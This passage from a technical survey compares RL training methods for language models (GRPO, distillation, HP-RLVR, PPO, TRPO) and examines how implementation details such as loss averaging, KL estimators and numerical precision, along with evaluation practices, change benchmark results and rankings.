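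The three training stacks don't isolate the effect of the code equally well. The two versions of verl used the same models, data and hyper-parameters but differed in the distillation loss and the surrounding code. The tinker run also changed the student, the teacher, the learning rate and the group size. After 40 steps on tinker, GRPO scored 54.2% on AIME 2024. Distillation scored 1.3%, and nearly all of its answers were cut off at the length limit.

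Runaway output length in plain distillation accounts for much of GRPO's lead. When a 4B student learned from an external 4B teacher, its outputs reached the 7,168-token limit within ten steps, and almost two-thirds of its final test answers contained a repeating loop. The nine results in GRPO's favor may therefore reflect one recurring failure of plain distillation rather than separately confirm GRPO's lead. Other researchers have proposed fixes for this failure that Liu and colleagues didn't test.

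### Two exceptions to GRPO's lead

Unlike GRPO, distillation works with a single rollout per prompt. The main comparison used eight for both, so distillation spent compute on rollouts it didn't need.

With one rollout per prompt and eight times as many updates, distillation from an external 8B teacher raised a 4B student's competition math score to 47.7%, overtaking GRPO, whose best was 38.8%. On code, the same change left distillation at 32 to 36%, more than 10 points below GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained on math and code together, distillation lost its lead on math, and with four domains the training became unstable.

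Even on math, the two methods weren't tuned quite equally. Each distillation update used 64 rollouts, whereas each GRPO update used 512. GRPO improved every time Liu and colleagues reduced its batch size, but they didn't go below 64 prompts. With eight prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, GRPO would have made as many updates as distillation from the same number of rollouts.

In the second exception, the teacher is a copy of the student that has already been trained with GRPO. A 4B student matched this teacher's 33.9% with a fiftieth of the compute that GRPO had used, again with one rollout per prompt. But training the teacher also takes compute, so the total for a single task is higher than with GRPO alone.

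The method saves compute when one model has to learn several tasks. Liu and colleagues trained separate GRPO models for math and code and distilled both into one student. This matched the accuracy of GRPO trained on the combined data with 42% less compute, including the compute used to train the teachers. Because the teachers are GRPO models, the method is better seen as a way of using GRPO than as an alternative that outperforms it.

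In an experiment with an OLMo model, GRPO brought the model to 40.0%. Distilling the trained model back into the original produced a student that scored 51.2%, with less than 10% additional compute. Liu and colleagues don't know why the student did so much better than its teacher.

### HP-RLVR on math, code and a text game

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, also train with one rollout per prompt, but without a separate teacher. Their algorithm, HP-RLVR, uses the average reward of all earlier rollouts as its baseline $b$. The advantage of token $j$ in a rollout with reward $R$ is

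$$A_j=(R-b)\,w_j .$$

To get the weight $w_j$, the model predicts the token twice, first from the preceding text alone and then also given the rest of the answer and whether it was correct. The weight is 0 if the two predictions are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge, so tokens whose prediction changes a lot get most of the credit or blame.

Chen and colleagues compared HP-RLVR with GRPO on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They averaged math scores over three competitions with 30 problems each, measured coding on 1,055 problems, and tested the models on 274 games in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks.

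| Size | Math, GRPO | Math, HP-RLVR | Code, GRPO | Code, HP-RLVR | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, HP-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.8 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 38.7 | 30.6 |
| 4B | 60.1 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 68.2 | 61.7 |
| 8B | 63.1 | 65.7 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

HP-RLVR leads on math and trails on code and ALFWorld at every size. The reversal between math and code is weak evidence, because a lead of 1 to 3 points on 90 math problems is well within chance, and so are the gaps on code. Only the ALFWorld gaps are hard to attribute to chance, since the three together come to about 2.5 standard errors. A further limitation is that each score is the best of four checkpoints from a single training run.

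In the math runs, Chen and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens during training but allowed answers up to 38 times as long in the test. About 42% of the answers in the 4B GRPO run hit the training limit. The paper's table has no scores for the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether either algorithm improved the models' math.

Both algorithms used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and trained for 100 steps. In the 8B runs, each step used 32 rollouts for GRPO and four for HP-RLVR, which made HP-RLVR 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast but presumably made its updates much noisier. A lower learning rate might have suited HP-RLVR better. GRPO leads on code and ALFWorld after an equal number of steps, but HP-RLVR might close some of the gap if both algorithms trained for the same amount of time, each at its own best learning rate.

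## Experiments that change the implementation and keep the algorithm

Training code contains many choices that papers mention only briefly or leave out, such as how to average the loss or how precisely to store numbers. Researchers can measure the effect of these choices by running one algorithm with the same hyper-parameters in different implementations. Two well-known early studies of this kind used simulated robots instead of language models.

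### TRPO in three codebases

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared public implementations of several algorithms, including TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and DDPG. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, explicitly limits how far each update may move the model's action probabilities, and PPO's clipping is a simpler substitute for that limit. DDPG learns partly from stored past experience.

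The table gives the average return (total reward per attempt) on two tasks in which a simulated body learns to run or hop. Each figure comes from five seeds and has its standard error next to it. All runs used networks of the same size.

| Algorithm and code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
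| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,201 ± 323 | 2,790 ± 62 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO scores 1,996 points higher than TRPO when TRPO runs in OpenAI's code, a lead of almost five standard errors. When TRPO runs in its original code, the lead is 262 points, less than one standard error. A researcher could therefore find a large improvement or no clear one, depending on which TRPO implementation they used.

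The scores clearly change with the implementation, but the evidence that the rankings change is weaker. PPO never falls clearly behind TRPO. On HalfCheetah, DDPG beats PPO by 2.9 standard errors in OpenAI's code and loses to it by 1.3 in rllab's, so only DDPG's lead is well supported.

Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two sets of five. The two average curves looked like results from different algorithms, and a test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.0016. That value overstates the significance of the difference, because the test treated points on the same training curve as independent. Even so, five seeds were evidently too few for a stable average. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer.

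### Moving PPO's additions to TRPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO usually beats TRPO. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the TRPO baselines lacked and that the PPO paper described briefly or not at all. These include rescaling rewards by their running standard deviation, normalizing the model's inputs, lowering the learning rate over time and limiting how fast the value model can change. None of these depends on PPO's clipping, so TRPO can use them too.

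Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained both algorithms with and without the additions. They tuned each version's hyperparameters and trained at least 80 agents for every score.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

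The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO scores higher on all three tasks. The two middle rows let us split that lead between the algorithm and the additions. On Walker2d, switching from TRPO to PPO lowers the score by 56 points without the additions and raises it by 242 with them, an average gain of 93. The additions raise TRPO's score by 259 points and PPO's by 557, an average gain of 408. The two averages add up to PPO's full lead of 501 points.

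| Part of PPO's lead | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the additions | 408 | 397 | 288 |
| From the algorithm | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Total | 501 | 470 | 220 |

The additions account for more than 80% of the lead on Walker2d and Hopper, and for more than all of it on Humanoid.

The order also changes on Humanoid, where PPO beats TRPO by 88 points when neither has the additions and TRPO beats PPO by 224 when both do. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so this is much stronger evidence of a rank reversal than most results on language models.

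In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, PPO is clearly better than TRPO on Walker2d and clearly worse on Humanoid when both have the same additions. The choice of algorithm therefore does matter, but its effect depends on the task. These results don't quite support their conclusion that the algorithm has no significant effect once both have the same additions.

Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid could also come from better tuning. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO and gave it a new schedule for its update limit, whereas PPO used the combination in the standard code.

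They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best additions to use with what remained. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than PPO, and 2,371 on Hopper. On Walker2d it scored 2,867, 425 points below PPO, so clipping sometimes matters more than the paper suggests.

### How to average the loss

Some of PPO's additions, such as normalizing a robot's sensor readings, have no obvious counterpart in language models, but code for language models has its own implementation details. One of the most disputed is loss aggregation, the rule for combining the losses of individual tokens.

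Suppose a batch has two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. GRPO's formula averages the loss within each response and then averages the two results. DAPO averages over all 1,100 tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as a maximum length of 3,000 tokens.

| Rule | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Long response's share of the total |
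|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response (GRPO) | 1/200 | 1/2,000 | 50% |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | 91% |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 1/6,000 | 1/6,000 | 91% |

When one response is ten times as long as another, averaging per response gives each token of the shorter one ten times the weight. The update therefore penalizes each token of the longer response less if both are wrong, and reinforces each token of the shorter response more if both are right. Training should therefore lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones.

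The other two rules give every token in a batch the same weight, but only DAPO's weight depends on the total number of tokens in the batch. If the second response had 100 tokens instead of 1,000, DAPO's rule would raise the weight of each token in the first from 1/1,100 to 1/200. With a constant divisor, the weight would stay at 1/6,000.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same length bias separately and adds a test with supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, which suggests that the wrong answers contribute much of the added length.

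### What the Dr. GRPO experiments measured

In their main test of Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using the same codebase, Oat. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this growth, and its wrong answers on five math benchmarks were much shorter. A comparison on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining gave similar results.

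*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* presents this as better token efficiency at the same reasoning performance. The experiment therefore shows that response lengths changed, but not that the ranking of the algorithms did. It also doesn't isolate loss aggregation, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. The effect on wrong answers matches the length argument's prediction, but a third run that changed only the aggregation would have shown whether aggregation caused it.

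The paper's best-known result comes from a different comparison, in which Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO and tested it against 7B models from other groups, with answers limited to 3,000 tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B (Dr. GRPO) | 43.3 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| PRIME-Zero-7B | 16.7 | 48.0 | 55.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zero-7B | 26.7 | 46.6 | 51.6 |
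| OpenReasoner-Zero-7B | 13.3 | 43.0 | 50.5 |

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the change to the loss because the other projects used their own code, data, prompts and algorithms. At least two of them, SimpleRL-Zero and OpenReasoner-Zero, used PPO code that divides by response length, so the length bias may be one of many reasons for the gap.

Dr. GRPO's first place also depends on AIME, where it solved 13 of 30 problems and PRIME-Zero solved 5. Without AIME, PRIME-Zero leads by 2.4 points. The length limit also lowered OpenReasoner-Zero's score, because its developers had trained it for longer answers. Its average rises from 43.0 to 45.9 with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

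The length correction doesn't always affect a study's conclusions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on correct answers with training only on wrong ones. To check whether GRPO's length bias had distorted the result, the paper repeats the experiment with the corrected loss and finds the same trends.

Code labeled "Dr. GRPO" may not implement the correction properly. Qi, Liu and colleagues, whose work on numerical precision is discussed below, found that verl's version didn't use the constant divisor correctly and fixed it for their own runs. Earlier comparisons that relied on verl's version may therefore have tested something other than Dr. GRPO.

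### Choices that suit base or aligned models

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind Dr. GRPO, tested loss aggregation and several other techniques separately. The experiments used one codebase, ROLL, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version (pretrained only) and an aligned version (trained further). The training data were three sets of 5,000 math questions (easy, medium and hard), and the tests were six math benchmarks.

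| Choice | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the loss | Over all tokens works better | Per response works better on most datasets |
| Raising the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28 | Little effect, or lower scores | Higher scores |

Here the ranking of two implementation choices changes with the backbone. GRPO and DAPO differ in both choices, so the result suggests how their ranking could reverse between a base model and an aligned one. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they compared the complete algorithms only on base models.

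The best clipping bound also varied with model size. The aligned 4B model did best at 0.32, the highest value tested, and the aligned 8B model did best at 0.28. Using the same bound for both would slightly favor one of them.

The effects of two other techniques depended on the data or the length limit. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch made training less stable on easy questions, where nearly all rewards were the same, but had little effect on hard ones. Leaving overlong answers out of the loss helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000, where most of the excluded answers were endless repetitions that the model could learn little from.

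The experiments end with Lite PPO, an algorithm that combines the two choices that had worked best on base models: averaging over all tokens, and subtracting the group's mean reward but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. That divisor is the same for every prompt, so it avoids GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions. Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. On the smaller base model, GRPO and DAPO peaked early and then collapsed.

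The order at the top of the ranking changed, but Lite PPO had an advantage. Liu and colleagues chose its parts based on how well they performed on the same models and benchmarks they then used for the comparison. Testing on new backbones, especially ones from outside the Qwen family, would be fairer.

Chance is also hard to rule out. The results are mostly smoothed curves, and the published configuration lists a single seed, 42. The aligned models gained only about 2% from RL in the baseline runs, which leaves little room for large differences between techniques. The listed settings also appear to give one update per batch, in which case clipping can matter only if the rollouts come from a slightly older model or a different engine. A large effect of the clipping bound would therefore be surprising.

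### Where the KL penalty enters

The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model has drifted from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $y$ an answer to the prompt $q$. Nobody can average over every possible answer, so the code estimates the divergence from the tokens in the rollouts. If $u$ is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model, the two common estimators are

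$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u .$$

Implementations also differ in where they put the KL estimate. Some subtract it from the reward as a fixed number, while others add it to the loss and differentiate it. PPO traditionally uses $K_1$ in the reward and GRPO uses $K_3$ in the loss, so comparing the algorithms with their usual code also compares two different penalties.

An example shows how much the combination matters. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training has raised A's probability to 0.9. $K_1$ is then 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, while $K_3$ is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Since A is drawn 90% of the time, both estimators average 0.37, the true divergence.

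But their average gradients are very different. The table shows how strongly each one pushes on A's log-odds. A positive number means the update moves the model back toward the reference.

| Estimator and place | Push toward the reference |
|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.20 |
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.20 |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.40 |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.20 |

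With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty's updates cancel on average and only add noise. With $K_3$ in the reward, the penalty moves the policy away from the reference model. B has the larger estimate, so the update makes B even rarer, although the reference model gives it half the probability.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the $K_1$ and $K_3$ estimators of the KL penalty, placing each in either the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with RLOO, using four penalty weights $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. $K_3$ in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every weight, and $K_1$ in the loss made several runs unstable. Training was stable with $K_1$ in the reward and with $K_3$ in the loss.

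Using $K_1$ in the reward gave better final scores than using $K_3$ in the loss. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the relative gains for Qwen2.5-7B were 6% on math tests and 19% on college science questions. For the Llama model, they were 16% and 4%.

Shah and colleagues attribute these gains to the correct gradient. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient with either estimator, and both versions outperform using $K_3$ only in the loss. These results support their explanation fairly well.

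But the same $\beta$ can produce penalties of different strengths. In the example with A and B, $K_3$ in the loss restrains the model twice as strongly as the true divergence would. Shah and colleagues found that larger values of $\beta$ lowered scores and that $K_3$ in the loss kept the model closer to the reference by one measure. Part of $K_3$'s disadvantage there could therefore come from too strong a penalty, and tuning $\beta$ separately would test this. In *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, the same coefficient seemed to restrain PPO more than GRPO.

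The KL penalty was more useful when rollouts came from much older versions of the model. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown with Dr. GRPO, using several delays between generating a rollout and training on it. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss stayed stable.

Scores changed in all of these experiments. Shah and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed within each comparison, so their results can't show whether a different penalty would change the ranking of PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Running two of these algorithms with both stable penalties would test this directly.

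### From rounding errors to biased updates

Training-rollout mismatch, the problem that stalled MiniMax's training, begins with rounding. The rollout engine generates an answer one token at a time, while the training engine processes the finished answer all at once. They do the same additions in different orders and on different parts of the hardware, so rounding can give them different results.

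Most training code stores numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16. The smallest BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so any value between them rounds to the nearer one. Suppose an engine adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003. If it starts with 1, each sum rounds back to 1, and the result is 1. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078.

FP16, an older format of the same size, uses more of its bits for precision and fewer for range. Its smallest number above 1 is about 1.00098. Both orders of addition give 1.0059, so the two engines produce the same result.

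With identical weights, the ratio of the two engines' probabilities for a response should be exactly 1, but small differences per token compound over a long response. If the probabilities differ by a random 1% per token, the ratio is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 2.4 for one of 8,000 tokens.

Such errors bias the updates because the gradient formula assumes that the rollouts come from the model being trained. Suppose the training engine gives a correct answer a probability of 0.20, but the rollout engine gives it 0.16. The answer then turns up on average 16 times in 100 rollouts instead of 20, so it gets only 80% of its proper weight. GRPO's usual clipping can't detect the problem, because the training engine computes both probabilities in the clipped ratio.

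Importance sampling corrects the bias by multiplying the answer's update by 0.20/0.16, or 1.25. For long answers, these ratios vary so much that training becomes noisy and slow. Practical versions therefore cap the ratio or discard rollouts whose ratio is too large. In GRPO code, they also need an extra pass through the model, which adds about 25% to the compute used for training.

### Do the gaps survive a change of precision?

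Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, replaced BF16 with FP16 in both the training and inference engines without changing the algorithms. In their measurements on long answers, this made the mismatch between the engines about 24 times smaller.

Their main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They sampled 40 answers to each MATH problem and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually reach almost 100% on these training problems, since all are within the model's ability.

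With BF16, most algorithms fell short. The table gives the highest training accuracy that two of them reached in each of two codebases. In the table, GRPO means Dr. GRPO, and the correction multiplies each token's update by a capped ratio.

| Algorithm, BF16 | verl | Oat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 84% |
| GRPO with token-level correction | 82% | 88% |

Both algorithms later collapsed in both codebases. The correction helped in each codebase, so the algorithms' order stayed the same. But switching codebases changed GRPO's peak by 11 points, more than the correction gained in either one. GRPO in Oat beat the corrected version in verl, so a researcher comparing those two scores would have ranked the algorithms the wrong way round.

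A correction based on the probability ratio of the whole response kept BF16 training stable and slowly reached 95%. GSPO stayed stable longer than GRPO with the token-level correction and earned higher rewards, although it doesn't use the rollout engine's probabilities.

With FP16, plain policy gradient with importance sampling reached 99% and beat every BF16 run. The gaps between algorithms almost disappeared. GRPO was slightly behind on AIME 2024 and slightly ahead on AIME 2025, as one would expect from noise on tests of 30 problems.

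Changing the precision shrank the gaps between the algorithms, and Qi and colleagues found no clear new order. Much of the ranking under BF16 apparently reflected how well each algorithm tolerates mismatched engines. This fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that higher precision greatly helps losses like DAPO's.

However, the test may make the algorithms look more alike than they are. When every algorithm gets close to 100% on 1,460 solvable questions, there is almost no room for differences in final accuracy. Harder training questions might bring some of the gaps back. Qi and colleagues also don't report repeated runs with different seeds, so small differences would be hard to detect.

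They also tested the two parts of the change separately. Using 32-bit numbers for the rollouts while keeping BF16 for training also prevented a collapse, but made generation nearly three times slower. This is good evidence that the mismatch causes much of the instability, since the algorithm and the training precision stayed the same.

The benefit of FP16 extended to several other backbones, though most of these tests used one algorithm each and can't show an effect on rankings:

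- OctoThinker-3B, a model built on Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps of GRPO with BF16 but trained smoothly with FP16.
- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with LoRA collapsed after about 600 steps with BF16 but not with FP16.
- Qwen3-14B-Base learned faster with DAPO and scored higher on AIME 2024.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, improved with all three algorithms that they tried.

FP16 can't store numbers above about 65,500, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent that rounding, training code usually multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Qi and colleagues expect that very large models may need more engineering to avoid overflow.

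### One configuration on two backends

The order in which a program loads its libraries can change a training run. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens with TRL and Unsloth, two popular fine-tuning libraries that both build on a third, Transformers. Unsloth speeds up training by replacing parts of Transformers when it loads. If a script loads Unsloth and then trains with TRL, TRL may also use some of Unsloth's replacements.

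Lyngkhoi and colleagues built a toolkit called AlignTune to prevent this. A user writes one configuration and selects TRL or Unsloth as the backend, the software that does the training. If the user selects TRL, AlignTune blocks Unsloth's changes. It supports PPO, DPO, GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO on both backends, but GSPO only on TRL.

AlignTune's benchmarks compare its two backends, TRL and Unsloth, on speed, memory use and evaluation scores. Running one algorithm on both backends can show whether its score changes, but detecting a change in ranking requires running at least two algorithms on each. Numerical precision should also be the same on both backends. AlignTune's example of DPO on Unsloth uses a model with 4-bit weights, so comparing it with a 16-bit TRL run would mix the effect of the library with the effect of rounding.

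## Audits of code and re-evaluation of published results

Testing a released model takes far less compute than training one, so outsiders can check published scores without repeating the training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested more than two dozen open models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The original papers had used different evaluation programs, sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, and between 1 and 64 answers per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all the models with one program on six math benchmarks, averaging ten runs on each of the three smallest benchmarks and three runs on each of the others. The model stays the same across these runs, so they differ only in the random sampling of answers.

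### How far an AIME score moves by chance

Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 30 AIME problems, never solves 17, and solves each of the other 8 half the time. On average it solves 9 problems, or 30%. The standard deviation of a single run is

$$\frac{\sqrt{8\times0.5\times0.5}}{30}=0.047,$$

or 4.7 points. This is close to what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8.

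Two runs of this hypothetical model have a 21% chance of differing by at least 10 points. Comparing one run of an old model with one run of an equally good new one therefore has about a 10% chance of showing a gain of at least 10 points. A researcher who makes ten runs and publishes the best has a 79% chance of reporting a score of 36.7% or more.

Averaging 30 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.9 points. However, the usual standard-error formula gives a single 30% score a total uncertainty of 8.4 points. The choice of problems contributes about 6.9 points, which averaging more runs does not reduce, and variation between runs contributes the rest (the two parts add as squares).

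### Decoding, hardware and evaluation code

Hochlehnert and colleagues also changed the test conditions one at a time.

| Change | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points for a 1.5B model, 6 for a 7B model |
| Evaluation program | 4.5 points for one model, none for another |

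Leaving out the chat template lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, and so did a tight limit on answer length.

The hardware effect may be mostly sampling noise. With identical software on two A100 machines, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.3% and 11.3% on AIME 2024. If each score averages ten runs, as most in the study do, the gap is 2.4 standard errors. A 7B model scored 53.0% on one type of GPU and 57.1% on another, a gap of 1.9 standard errors. These are among the more striking of several comparisons, so chance could explain much of them. A tiny rounding difference can change one sampled token and therefore the rest of the answer, so changing hardware has much the same effect as changing the seed. Averaging more runs reduces the noise from both.

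### Which gains survived

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-tested some of the same models with 32 answers per problem. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for six models that other groups had trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
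|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 48.1 | 48.3 | 45.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | – |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | – |

Open-RS3 drops from second place to last. Its published score is exactly 14 of 30 problems, which is consistent with a single run. But that score is 3.7 standard deviations above the average that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, so one lucky run probably doesn't fully explain it.

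Both re-tests rank the four models they share in the same order (Kendall's tau of 1), but the tau between that order and the published one is only 0.33. Two unrelated rankings of four models would agree completely one time in 24, so this is fairly good evidence that standardized testing gives a more stable ranking than published scores do.

In Tu and colleagues' comparison, six of seven published AIME 2024 scores were higher than the re-tested ones, but on other tests five of seven were lower. This pattern would make sense if developers had picked checkpoints or settings based on their AIME 2024 results. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences come from mismatched metrics and decoding settings.

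Hochlehnert and colleagues compared each model with the model it was trained from, problem by problem, and counted a gain as significant only if the p-value was below 0.01. Open-RS3 and STILL-3 showed no significant gain on any of the six benchmarks. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL each improved significantly on three, and Nemotron on all six. Three RL models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero) improved significantly on the three larger benchmarks. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of that backbone still scored higher on MATH-500 (82.9%) than all three (76.5% to 79.4%).

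A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, neither DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain nor DisCO's 10.3-point gain was significant. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on the same problems, and the significance test was unlikely to detect a gain of that size.

The 7B Oat-Zero model, trained with Dr. GRPO, owed its published first place to a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024, based on one answer per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.0%, below the 30.7% for LIMR, which uses the same backbone.

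They also conclude that RL models overfit to AIME 2024, because the models score lower on AIME 2025. But the models without RL training also score lower on AIME 2025, so it is better to compare the gains from RL on each test.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Nemotron, 1.5B | 19.6 | 10.7 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR, 7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
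| LUFFY, 7B | 6.0 | 14.6 |

DeepScaleR kept almost all of its gain on the newer test, and LUFFY, which learns from another model's solutions as well as its own, gained more on the newer test than on the older one. Oat-Zero and LIMR lost their gains. Both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so contamination of the older test may explain their results better than overfitting during RL. But LUFFY starts from the same model, so contamination can't be the only influence.

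### Starting scores that were too low

A gain can also look too large because the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared RL papers. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the scores from Qwen's developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues, without running any models themselves. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

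Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL fine-tuning. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. The last column of the table shows the gains recalculated from this higher baseline.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
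| Most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Chosen wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The recalculation assumes that a better test setup would raise the untrained model's score but not the trained models' scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* objected that it might raise every score by 15 points, leaving the gains unchanged. The authors agreed that re-testing every model would be better, but they knew of no released checkpoints. They also cited two other papers that measured about 64% for the untrained model. Those measurements support the higher starting score but don't show whether the trained models' scores would rise too.

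*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, is in effect a reply. It attributes differences between published baselines to prompts and reports that the team's results hold across several prompts. It also reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. If the starting score was 49.4%, the untrained model reached 68.8%, only 2 points below the model trained on random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect.

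This partly supports Chandak and colleagues, since changing the prompt can apparently achieve much of what random rewards do. It doesn't show how much the training itself added, but someone could find out by testing the untrained model and the released models linked on the team's page with the same prompts. The version of the paper presented at ICML 2026 still gives the original gains.

Another of the seven papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique, the paper reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the model before this training, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9, still a large improvement.

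A third paper, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded a model for being confident. The untrained model often failed to follow the paper's GSM8K answer format. With the more common boxed format, it scored higher than the trained model, according to the same summary.

An understated starting score can change the order of algorithms across papers when they are compared by gain, though not within a paper, where all the algorithms share the same starting score. Suppose one algorithm goes from an understated 49% to 71%, and another goes from a correctly measured 64% to 76%. The first has the larger gain, 22 points against 12, but the second produced the better model.

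### Failed runs in 50 repositories

Evaluation code also needs a rule for when a program crashes, a grader times out or an answer is unreadable. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, while model B solves 66 and never crashes. B wins by 66% to 60% if crashes count as failures, but A wins by 75% to 66% if the code leaves them out.

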